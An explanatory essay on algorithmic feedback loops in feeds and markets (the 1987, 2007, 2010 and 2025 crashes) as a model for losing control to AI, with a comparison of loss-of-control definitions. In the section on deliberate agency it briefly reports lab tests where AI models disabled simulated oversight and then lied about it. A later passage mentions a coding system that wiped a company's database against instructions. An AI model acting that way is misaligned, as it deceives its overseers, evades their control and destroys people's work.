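# Algorithmic Feedback Loops in Social Media and Markets as a Model for Losing Control to AI

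## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as its own input. The loop amplifies if the returning output causes more change and damps if it causes less. A thermostat is part of a damping loop, because it switches the heating off when the room is warm. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker is part of an amplifying loop, which produces a howl. Computer programs now run both kinds of loop on a large scale. Social media companies order posts by predicting how users will respond, and they train the predictions on responses to earlier posts. Trading firms run programs that react to prices the same programs move. Online sellers use software that sets prices based on those set by a rival's software.

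People have blamed algorithmic feedback loops for market crashes, high prices and political hostility, though the quality of the evidence varies widely. Some writers on AI safety also treat these loops as a small-scale model of how people might lose control of their own affairs. The claim has three parts. First, systems that optimise, meaning they push some measured quantity as high as possible, can produce outcomes that nobody chose. Second, they have already done so in markets and on social media. Third, these cases show how people could lose control to advanced AI that does not aim to take it, as in the scenarios of Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, and Jan Kulveit and his colleagues.

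Arithmetic is enough to show that outcomes nobody chose are possible, but whether they have happened has to be checked against the record in each case. Extending the claim to advanced AI is an argument from analogy, and it holds only as far as the cases resemble AI in the relevant respects. The phrase "nobody chose" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody wanted the outcome, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody could stop it. A company that adopts a ranking rule, learns what the rule does and keeps it has made a choice, even if it never wanted the effects.

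### The arithmetic of an amplifying loop

Suppose that some event pushes a price down by an amount s, and that every fall causes a further fall g times as large. The number g is the gain of the loop: the share of a change that returns as further change on each pass. The original shock contributes s, the next pass gs, the one after that g²s, and so on. Call the total T. Everything after the original shock is a copy of the whole series, shrunk by the factor g, so T = s + gT, which gives

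T = s/(1 − g).

With a gain of 0.5, a shock of 100 becomes 200. With a gain of 0.9 it becomes 1,000. At a gain of exactly 1, each pass adds another 100 for ever, and above 1 each pass adds more than the one before, so the total has no limit. (The formula also covers damping loops, which have negative gain: at −0.5 the shock of 100 shrinks to about 67.)

The total is far more sensitive to changes in the gain, g, when g is near 1. Raising g from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the total from 200 to 222, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the total from 1,000 to 2,000. A loop can therefore run for years without trouble and then go badly wrong after a modest change in conditions, so its past record is a poor guide to its future behavior.

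How long people have to notice a loop and step in depends on its gain and on how long each pass takes. At a gain of 0.5, the loop reaches 99% of its total effect after seven passes, and at 0.9 it does so after 44. Those 44 passes last about six weeks if each one takes a day, but less than half a second if each takes a hundredth of a second.

"No limit" means that something other than shrinking shocks has to stop the growth. Every real quantity stops growing eventually, for example when an amplifier reaches full power or sellers run out of shares.

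Two booksellers on Amazon once supplied a very pure example of a feedback loop, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites in passing. Each seller used a program that repriced its stock automatically, and together the two programs drove the price of one book above $23 million. Sensible rules could do this. Suppose one program charges 1.25 times its rival's price, perhaps because the seller trusts its good reputation to justify a premium, and the other charges 0.99 times its rival's price, so as to be slightly cheaper. (These multipliers are invented.) A full round multiplies any price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, which is the gain. A $100 book passes $23 million on the 58th round. Neither seller wanted a price that no one would pay, but the gain depends on both rules together, so it can be harmful even when each rule looks reasonable on its own.

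### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Unlike the repricing programs, which followed fixed rules, many of the systems that people worry about maximise something. This is usually a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the owners or users want. Test scores, for example, are a proxy for education. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

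The law applies to human organisations as well as to AI. Chin and colleagues mention the bank Wells Fargo, whose staff had strong incentives to get customers to open additional accounts and set up numerous fake ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right but did not make its answers more accurate.

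Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that offers an explanation of why optimising a proxy would do harm, rather than just less good than hoped. The model describes the state of the world as a list of features, all of them good to have. True value depends on every feature, while the proxy depends on only some. Resources are finite, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits down to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, one could raise the proxy further by moving resources from that feature to one the proxy counts.

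Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best available state has both at about 3.32. Someone who cannot measure beauty starts from x = 3 and y = 3, a total value of 6, and maximises happiness alone as a proxy for total value. Spare resources let happiness rise to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which lifts the total to nearly 6.6. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty. At x = 4, beauty is down to 2 and the total is back at 6. Most of the damage comes at the very end, while the proxy is still improving, because raising happiness from 4 to about 4.25 removes all the remaining beauty and leaves a total of about 4.25.

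To get from this pattern to a general warning, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a questionable technical condition, Compactness. It roughly means that one cannot keep moving in any direction without either running out of resources or falling below a given level of true value. Neth argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem built on it shows only that proxy optimisation would be harmful if the omitted features could fall low enough, and perhaps they cannot. If the same example starts at x = 2 and y = 2, maximising happiness slightly raises total value, from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a floor, though proxies can plainly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

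Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to apply to real cases. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. The starting point (3, 3) satisfies it and (2, 2) does not. So whether a proxy leaves people worse off than before depends on how much of the unmeasured good they started with. Judging this for a social media feed requires knowing what users' lives and politics were like without it, which a theorem can't establish.

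The results have two further limits. They describe the state that optimisation tends towards in the long run, but not how soon the harm begins. They also assume that no one stops the optimisation. Neth discusses a remedy called "chill optimization", in which people maximise the proxy until they notice things getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This works only if people can tell that things are getting worse and are able and willing to stop. Much of the dispute about feeds and markets is about whether anyone met these conditions.

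### How a feed scores posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. For every post that might appear in a user's feed, it typically estimates the probability of several responses, such as a click, a like, a comment or a share. These recorded responses go by the collective name of engagement. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

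score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

It then shows the highest-scoring posts near the top. Real systems add other stages, such as filters for prohibited material and limits on how much comes from one source, but the weighted sum is the core.

Suppose a feed predicts only likes and comments. A family photograph has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. An angry political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10, the photograph scores 0.30 and the political post 0.45, so the political post ranks first. If the company cuts the weight on comments to 2, the scores become 0.22 and 0.13, and the photograph ranks first, although the predictions are the same. Someone at the company picks the weights, so a feed is a less clear example of an outcome nobody chose than two programs interacting over a book.

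The loop closes in at least two places. Users can respond only to what they see, so the ranking shapes the data from which the software learns its next predictions. Writers can also see which posts reach a large audience. If angry posts do well, some writers will produce more of them, which changes the supply of posts as well as their order. Boredom weakens the loop, since a user who has seen forty posts on one subject may well ignore the next. Only measurement can show which of these effects is larger, and so whether the gain of a given feed is anywhere near 1.

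### How an order book runs short of buyers

Most share trading takes place through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Each buyer states how many shares they want and the most they will pay per share, and each seller states how many they are offering and the least they will accept. When a trader wants to sell at once, the exchange matches the order with the highest-priced buyer, then the next highest, and so on until all the shares are sold.

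Suppose the book holds buyers for 500 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.99 and 200 at $9.95. An order to sell 900 shares uses up the first two groups and half of the third, so the last shares sell at $9.95, half a percent below the starting price. If the book instead holds buyers for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.95, 200 at $9.50 and 500 at $8.00, the same order ends at $8.00, a fall of 20%. The fall is larger because the second book has less liquidity, which is how much of an asset people can buy or sell without moving its price much. The company is the same in both cases, and the seller is no more anxious.

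Much of the liquidity in modern markets comes from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold most stock only briefly. These firms can cancel their offers as quickly as they post them, and they have good reason to when prices become volatile.

The gain of the loop depends on liquidity. Suppose that selling $1 million of shares lowers the price by 0.1%, and that every 0.1% fall triggers another $0.5 million of sales from investors whose rules or lenders require them to sell as prices drop. The gain is 0.5, so the total fall is twice the initial one. If half the buyers then withdraw, $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.2%, which triggers another $1 million of sales. The gain is now 1, although no seller has changed a rule, and the price keeps falling until new buyers arrive. If falling prices are what makes buyers withdraw, the gain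 rises while the loop is running, so a calculation from the previous day's figures will underestimate it. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when a price moves too far too fast, gives people time to decide whether they want to buy.

### Deliberate agency

None of these systems has to want anything. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with something like wants, so it helps to name what a feed or an order book lacks. A system has deliberate agency if it represents a goal and chooses actions as means to that goal, including actions that prevent people from correcting it. A program that sorts posts by a weighted sum does maximise a quantity, but its calculation doesn't include the engineer who may change the weights tomorrow, so it can't treat her as an obstacle.

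The closest term to deliberate agency in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is "agentic capabilities", which cover acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, using tools and achieving goals in spite of obstacles. Bengio and colleagues define these by what a system observably does, and leave aside whether it is conscious. Chin and colleagues similarly hold that an AI system can count as setting goals once it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. Deliberate agency requires slightly more, because the system must represent a goal internally, and behaviour is only evidence that it does. Bengio and colleagues report some suggestive evidence from laboratory tests, in which AI models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. A repricing program could not do anything comparable, because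 it can only change prices.

However, a process that is hard to stop doesn't necessarily have agency, because it can be hard to correct even when nothing in it is trying to resist. Some loops finish before anyone can react, and others continue because each participant would lose money by being the first to leave.

### What counts as losing control

Writers on AI use "loss of control" in several senses, and the evidence from markets and social media feeds looks strong for some of them and irrelevant to others.

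Chin and colleagues offer the broadest definition of control, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, however dependable it is, because it would happen anyway. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set goals and revise them. They need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, with enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, and the parts of the system must not work against the whole. The howling loudspeaker is a failure of the cycle. The $23 million book is a failure of alignment, because two sellers who both served Amazon's larger goal of a profitable marketplace ended up making a sale impossible. No machine gained control in either case, and Chin and colleagues insist that people can lose control through disruption alone. They add that one must always ask who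 has lost control and at what level, since a delivery company can lose a truck and still deliver the goods.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control much more narrowly. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which no one any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They discuss only *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight, and set aside *passive* loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they can no longer steer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, attributes the passive kind to competitive pressure and trust in the systems' decisions, and also covers only the active kind. It excludes AI that is merely unpredictable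 and pursues no goal.

There are practical reasons for such a strict definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition because it reserves the term for catastrophic and existential cases, which call for a different emergency response. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) want to keep officials from raising false alarms. They searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sorted events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They call minor, easily contained events Deviation and do not count them as loss of control. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain at great expense, and Strict loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction.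 The lower boundary for loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapt from an American assessment of national risks. They exclude human disempowerment, which Kulveit and his colleagues write about, as too uncertain.

The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models falls somewhere in between. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that, read literally, this could already apply to some cases, such as a coding system that wiped a company's database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

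In a crash like the one in the United States on 6 May 2010, trading programs sell to one another, prices fall by several per cent within minutes, and most of the loss is recovered within the hour. On the broad definition this is a loss of control, because investors cannot sell near the going price and the exchange cannot keep the market orderly. It is a limited one, because the higher goal of a working stock market survives. On the Safety Report's definition it is not a loss of control, and would not be one even if prices fell ten times as far. Ordinary trading programs are not general-purpose AI, none of them undermines anyone's oversight, and an exchange can halt trading at moderate cost. The European wording also excludes the crash, because every firm can shut down its own program at any moment. Nobody controls the price that results from the programs trading with one another, but a definition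 applied to one model at a time does not cover this.

The scheme of Stix and colleagues classifies brief market crashes inconsistently, even if we stretch it to cover trading programs. By its verbal definitions, a crash that reverses within the hour is easy to contain and so belongs under Deviation. But they use a single figure, economic cost, to estimate both severity and persistence, and a brief crash can wipe far more than $1.4 billion off the value of shares. If those paper losses count, the event moves into the bounded category and scores high for persistence despite being brief. They acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, and a fast loop can combine high severity with very low persistence.

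So the same crash counts as a small loss of control under the broad definition and as none under the narrow one. With the broad definition, the claim that optimising systems have already reduced people's control is fairly easy to defend. It is also modest, because Chin and colleagues hold that nobody ever has complete control and that people have been losing degrees of it for a long time. With the narrow definition, markets and feeds provide only analogies. Counting a crash as lost control in the broad sense, and then concluding that AI systems may come to operate outside anyone's control in the narrow sense, switches definitions partway through the argument. To justify that conclusion, one would have to show what turns a brief, local loss into one that people cannot reverse, and high gain alone does not do that.

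## Rules that sell into a falling market: 1987, 2007 and 2025

An investor who cannot afford to lose more than a certain sum may sensibly decide in advance to sell some shares whenever prices fall. One small investor's sales barely affect the price, but if enough investors follow the same rule, each fall leads to sales that push the price down further. A precaution that would protect one investor alone then makes things worse for all of them. Something like this happened to American pension funds in October 1987, to hedge funds in August 2007 and on cryptocurrency exchanges in October 2025, though it is harder to establish how much of each fall it explains.

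### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 31% between the close of trading on Tuesday 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. It fell by 22.6% on the Monday alone, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan gave the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, led by Nicholas Brady, 60 days to find out what had happened. Its report (1988) traced the first falls to bad trade figures and a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and put much of the blame for the later falls on a product called portfolio insurance.

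Portfolio insurance imitated a put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. A fund can limit its losses by owning puts on its shares. In 1987, however, the market for puts on share indices was too small to cover large funds, as McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes* explains, so the alternative was to copy a put. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, dates the technique to a 1973 paper on option pricing by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, which showed that an investor can reproduce an option's payoff by continually adjusting a mix of shares and cash. To copy a put, a fund sells shares as they fall and buys them back as they rise.

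A simplified version of the rule, with invented numbers, shows how this works. A fund worth $100 million is managed so that its value never falls below $80 million. Its cushion is its current value minus $80 million. The fund holds shares worth four times the cushion and keeps the rest in cash. At the start the cushion is $20 million, so the fund holds $80 million of shares. Share prices then fall by 10% three times in a row.

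| Share prices | Value of fund ($m) | Cushion ($m) | Shares the rule allows ($m) | Shares to sell ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Down 10% | 92.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Down another 10% | 87.2 | 7.2 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| Down another 10% | 84.3 | 4.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |

Share prices are now 27% lower, but the fund has lost less than 16% and is still above its floor. If it had sold nothing, it would be worth $78.3 million. The protection costs money when prices bounce. If they had returned to their starting level after the first fall, the fund would have had only $97.3 million, because it sold $24 million of shares near the bottom. According to *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a recollection on stories.finance by someone who worked for the Brady commission, the strategy was appealing because these small losses would add up to less than the price of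 a real put as long as the market was calmer than option prices implied.

Unlike a real put, whose seller has already promised to cover losses below the floor, the copy works only if the fund can find buyers near the current price every time it needs to sell. In the example, a fall of more than 25% before the fund could trade would wipe out the cushion and leave the fund below its floor.

Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. When futures were cheap relative to the shares, traders called index arbitrageurs made money by buying the futures and selling the shares at the same time. Their trades soon spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the New York Stock Exchange.

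The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, after growing more than fourfold in 1987. The day after the crash, the Los Angeles Times (1987) had reported estimates of up to $61 billion. A typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall, much like the rule in the example. The market had fallen by about 10% by the end of Friday 16 October, so even on the lower estimate portfolio insurers should have sold $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

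The loop's gain depends on how much selling a fall in prices required and how far that selling lowered prices further. The figures above give the first part. If $60 billion of insured shares required $12 billion of sales after a 10% fall, each further 1% required about $1.2 billion more, or $1.8 billion on the higher estimate. If $1.2 billion of selling lowered prices by 0.2%, the gain was 0.2, but if it lowered prices by 1%, the gain was 1 and the selling could sustain itself. Insurers had judged the market's capacity from ordinary days, when their sales met plenty of buyers. The Task Force called this an "illusion of liquidity", which disappeared when everyone wanted to sell at once.

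Portfolio insurance may also have helped push prices up before the crash. Pension fund managers who adopted it typically bought more shares as the market rose, because they thought they could sell quickly if it fell.

### Monday and Tuesday

On Monday 19 October portfolio insurers sold just under $400 million of futures in the first half hour. Prices rallied for about an hour from 11:00, after arbitrageurs who had sold shares at the opening hurried to buy futures. From about 11:40 the insurers' selling overwhelmed the rally. By 2:00 they had sold another $1.3 billion of futures and about $900 million of shares, and the Dow had dropped from 2,140 to 1,950. One investor sold thirteen batches of shares worth almost $100 million each. Financial History (2018) identifies the seller as Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, acting for General Motors. The seller stopped at about 2:00, and the Dow recovered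 to 2,000 before falling to 1,738 by the close.

Other institutions sold heavily too. In the Task Force's sample of large institutions, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of shares on the New York exchange that day and portfolio insurers sold $1.7 billion. But the mutual funds bought almost as much as they sold, so their net sales were only $0.2 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for the insurers. In futures, the insurers sold $4.0 billion and bought $0.1 billion. Even so, the insurers carried out only a small fraction of the sales their formulas required, which came to $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode.

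Because the rules were predictable, traders at other institutions could see that insurers had sold less than their rules required and would have to sell more. Some of these traders sold first, planning to buy back at a lower price. Their selling pushed prices down, which required insurers to sell even more.

Tuesday's trading was close to an experiment on the effect of portfolio insurance. Futures fell by 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, when the Chicago exchange suspended trading in them and cut most portfolio insurers off from the market. The Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1:00, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The timing fits the idea that the insurers' selling was driving the fall, but the suspension also removed a cheaper alternative to buying shares and stopped the display of very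 low futures prices that had been frightening people.

The lasting recovery came from people with money who chose to intervene. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve had promised to supply the financial system with cash. During the day, large companies announced buybacks of their own shares that totaled more than $6 billion by evening, and the Dow closed up more than 100 points. The Task Force recommended circuit breakers so that later halts would follow a plan.

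### Rival explanations of the crash

Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national stock markets. Nineteen fell by more than 20% in October 1987. The American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency and the eleventh smallest in a common currency. Asian markets outside Japan began to fall steeply before New York opened on 19 October. Markets with computer-directed trading tended to fall by less than those without it. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had responded to world market movements from the start of 1981 to September 1987. *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies*, a later paper, concludes that such similar crashes in so many countries cast doubt on any explanation that applies to just one.

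This is strong evidence against blaming portfolio insurance for the whole crash, but weaker evidence about what happened within the United States. A sample of 23 countries is small, and those with computer-directed trading may have had steadier markets for other reasons. The order of events doesn't rule out influence from New York, where insurers had been selling since the previous Wednesday. Comparing monthly falls also can't explain why American prices fell when they did on the Monday. Futures led the fall that day, and insurers made up over 40% of futures trading, excluding trades by market makers.

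Shiller doubted the importance of portfolio insurance for a different reason. Investors had always had rules of thumb for cutting losses, and those who bought portfolio insurance might have sold anyway. He surveyed investors just after the crash and found that 10.2% of institutions had some policy of selling after a loss, while 5.5% used portfolio insurance. These percentages count institutions rather than dollars, which matters a good deal because three insurers made most of the insured sales. Still, the formula might have replaced managers' judgement without much changing what they did.

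He himself attributed the crash to investors' state of mind. About a third of the individual investors and half of the institutions told him that they had thought or talked about 1929 in the days before the crash. He thought that when prices fell, many investors concluded that the crash they had half expected had arrived, and sold. He acknowledged that nobody had measured such moods well enough to establish this. If he is right, the crash still involved an amplifying loop, because people sold in response to falling prices, but the loop was driven mostly by fear and could have happened without computers.

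The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading, called strategies using futures a significant factor in speeding up and worsening the 1987 declines, but not the sole cause. Baigent and Massaro (2005) argue in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash* that only portfolio insurance can plausibly explain the sequence and size of the events. That is hard to reconcile with larger falls in other countries. Portfolio insurance more likely amplified a worldwide fall, though the sales figures alone cannot show by how much.

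### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The funds that suffered in August 2007 kept their strategies secret, unlike portfolio insurance, which was openly sold and widely discussed, and they had little idea how similar their strategies were. Many were "market-neutral" hedge funds, private investment funds that buy some shares and sell short an equal value of others. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, which makes money if their price falls. When the whole market rises or falls, the gains and losses of such a fund should therefore roughly cancel out. Yet from 7 to 9 August several very successful funds of this kind had the worst losses in their history, and the market as a whole rose on the first two of those days.

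Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, on the theory that prices tend to overshoot and come back. The size of each position is proportional to the gap:

position in share i = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on i − yesterday's average return),

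where N is the number of shares. A share that beat the average by 2% gets a short position twice as large as one that beat it by 1%. The positions add up to zero, so the strategy is market-neutral. The two economists ran it on daily prices for thousands of American shares from 1995 to August 2007, ignoring trading costs.

The strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably because more money was chasing the same opportunities. A fund could maintain its profits only by borrowing more. To match its 1998 average return, the strategy would have needed long and short positions totaling about eight times its capital in 2006 and nine times in 2007. Khandani and Lo used eight times capital as a realistic figure for August 2007.

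| Daily return | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of 2 times capital | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| Positions of 8 times capital | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

The more leveraged version lost a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that held its positions through the week would have lost only 1.72%, by the sum of its daily returns. A fund that cut its positions each evening to keep them at eight times its shrinking capital would have finished about 5.5% down, because it earned Friday's gain on smaller positions. A fund that sold everything on Thursday night would have missed the rebound.

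From this pattern Khandani and Lo inferred that one or more large funds had closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on American mortgages. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds then lost money for reasons unrelated to the companies, and many cut their own positions in response, which spread the losses further. Khandani and Lo call this risk-cutting "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Their best evidence is the rebound, because prices distorted by hurried trading should recover once the trading ends. If the strategy had stopped working, there would have been no particular reason for prices to recover.

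They called all this a hypothesis. They could not tell whether the first fund had been forced to sell or had chosen to take less risk, and their single strategy was much cruder than anything a large fund used. They lacked trading records and figures on how much the funds had borrowed. The hedge fund database they used to estimate the size of the industry relied on voluntary reports and left out many of the funds in the news.

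A second paper by Khandani and Lo (2011) with almost the same title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, used finer data and found that the trouble had begun in July and continued until the end of the year. It dates one burst of selling to the morning of 1 August and another to the morning of 6 August, a day before the large losses in the original simulation. The paper also simulated a fast market-making strategy, which earns money by always standing ready to buy and sell. The strategy's losses that week suggested that market-making firms had suddenly withdrawn money from the market from 8 August, leaving fewer buyers just as the funds were selling. The general explanation still held, but daily prices had made the episode look shorter and more sudden than it was.

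### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

In 1987 and 2007 a fund manager could ignore the formula or ask a lender for more time. On cryptocurrency exchanges, software often makes the sale. The main product is the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of a coin and never expires. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position in bitcoin. A 10% fall would use up the whole deposit, and a larger one would leave the trader owing money that the exchange might never collect. The exchange's software therefore liquidates the position earlier, perhaps after a 9% fall, by selling it at whatever price it can get. Liquidation protects the traders on the other side, whose profits come from the losers' deposits, but it also adds a sale to a falling market and may trigger more liquidations.

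If prices fall too fast, the program cannot sell before the deposit runs out, and the exchange covers the remaining loss from an insurance fund. When that fund is empty too, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging. The program closes the positions of traders who are making money, even if they want to keep them. Exchanges usually choose these traders by a ranking based on their profit and leverage. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) traces the practice to the exchange Huobi in 2015 and identifies 10 and 11 October 2025 as its largest use, when liquidations exhausted insurance funds and several exchanges used it at once.

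*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives the most precise total, though only for one exchange, Hyperliquid. In the paper's sample, automatic deleveraging there closed about $2.05 billion of positions on 10 October, and the paper examines a concentrated burst between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. The $2.05 billion is the face value of the contracts, not the money anyone lost. It excludes ordinary liquidations and all other exchanges, so it covers only part of the event.

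Deleveraging of this kind can interrupt the loop, because it cancels a loser's contract against a winner's without offering anything for sale to the public. But the winners lose their positions. Some may have held them to offset a risk elsewhere, and might then need to sell something else. The procedure also seems to have hurt Hyperliquid. *Autodeleveraging* reports that the value of contracts open there fell by nearly half after 10 October, while Binance, a larger rival, recovered, and that several critics blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive use of the procedure.

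A tariff announcement set off the fall. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) tried to measure the liquidations directly and found "subcritical branching": on average, each liquidation set off less than one more, so the gain was below 1. Such a loop can still enlarge a first wave of forced sales many times over, but the cascade needed a push from outside and would have died out without one. The measurement covers only this event, because the trading log it requires begins in May 2025, after the six earlier cascades that the paper compares.

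October's cascade also came with less warning than theory might suggest. A system approaching a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Bitcoin's price showed this slowing before five of the seven cascades, but not before October's. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compares a similar set of seven, also finds that early signs differ between events. Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations, so outsiders can't check how strong the loop was on one of the largest exchanges. The paper infers the liquidations' effects from changes in open contracts and in the balance of buying and selling.

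### When many firms use the same model

The three cases differ in how much the participants knew about one another. Portfolio insurers followed versions of a published technique, and crypto traders accepted an exchange's rules when they opened an account. The market-neutral funds each built their own models and hired skilled people to make them different. Khandani and Lo suggest that the models ended up alike because the funds used the same historical prices, and so found the same patterns to exploit, and because many managers checked their risks with software from the same few suppliers.

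A thought experiment in their 2007 paper separates the quality of a strategy from its popularity. Suppose several large funds buy every share whose official identification number is odd and sell short every share whose number is even. No one would expect this rule to make money. But if one of the funds has to close its positions quickly, the others will lose money, as will anyone else who owns the odd-numbered shares. The losses depend on how much the holdings overlap and how fast the fund closes its positions.

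Standard measures of risk miss this because they estimate future losses from past price movements. A fund that looks at ten calm years will conclude that its shares are easy to sell, without allowing for what would happen if every similar fund sold on the same morning. Calm also encourages more borrowing, which makes the eventual sales larger. A fund that sees the danger can borrow less, but it then earns less than its competitors and may lose investors to them. Khandani and Lo point out that a general agreement to reduce borrowing would be unstable because each manager would gain by breaking it while the others complied.

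AI could increase the overlap if many firms took their forecasts or risk limits from a few widely used models. Firms might then take the same positions because of a shared error, and all sell on the same warning. For now this is a forecast by analogy. The three events offer no direct evidence for it, because the programs involved were an option formula, conventional statistics and an exchange's liquidation rule. Firms might also use the same model differently, with different data and tolerance for loss. Measuring the overlap in advance would require comparing positions across many firms, which have good commercial reasons to keep them secret.

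## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs with different models and purposes caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010. One was selling futures to protect a mutual fund company against falling share prices. High-frequency traders' programs were buying contracts and reselling them within seconds, and arbitrageurs' programs were profiting from gaps between the prices of futures and shares. Together they drove the American stock market down more than 5% in under five minutes, and it recovered most of the loss within half an hour. UC Santa Cruz (2016) puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

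### From 2:32 to 3:00

The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The central market was for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and all trading was electronic and took place on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

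Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled investors since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5%, and offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, it had used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

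High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally held, and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The price of the E-mini fell 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, as they had in 1987, so share prices fell too.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began rapidly trading contracts with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

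At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders with an exchange, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and these orders can trigger one another. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Flash Crash* that Stop Logic halts trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, which was then a little over half a percent of its price. During the halt traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

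The worst prices for individual shares came after that. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to pause after a large price move, so that staff could check whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned but offered to trade fewer shares or at less favorable prices, and a significant number left the market.

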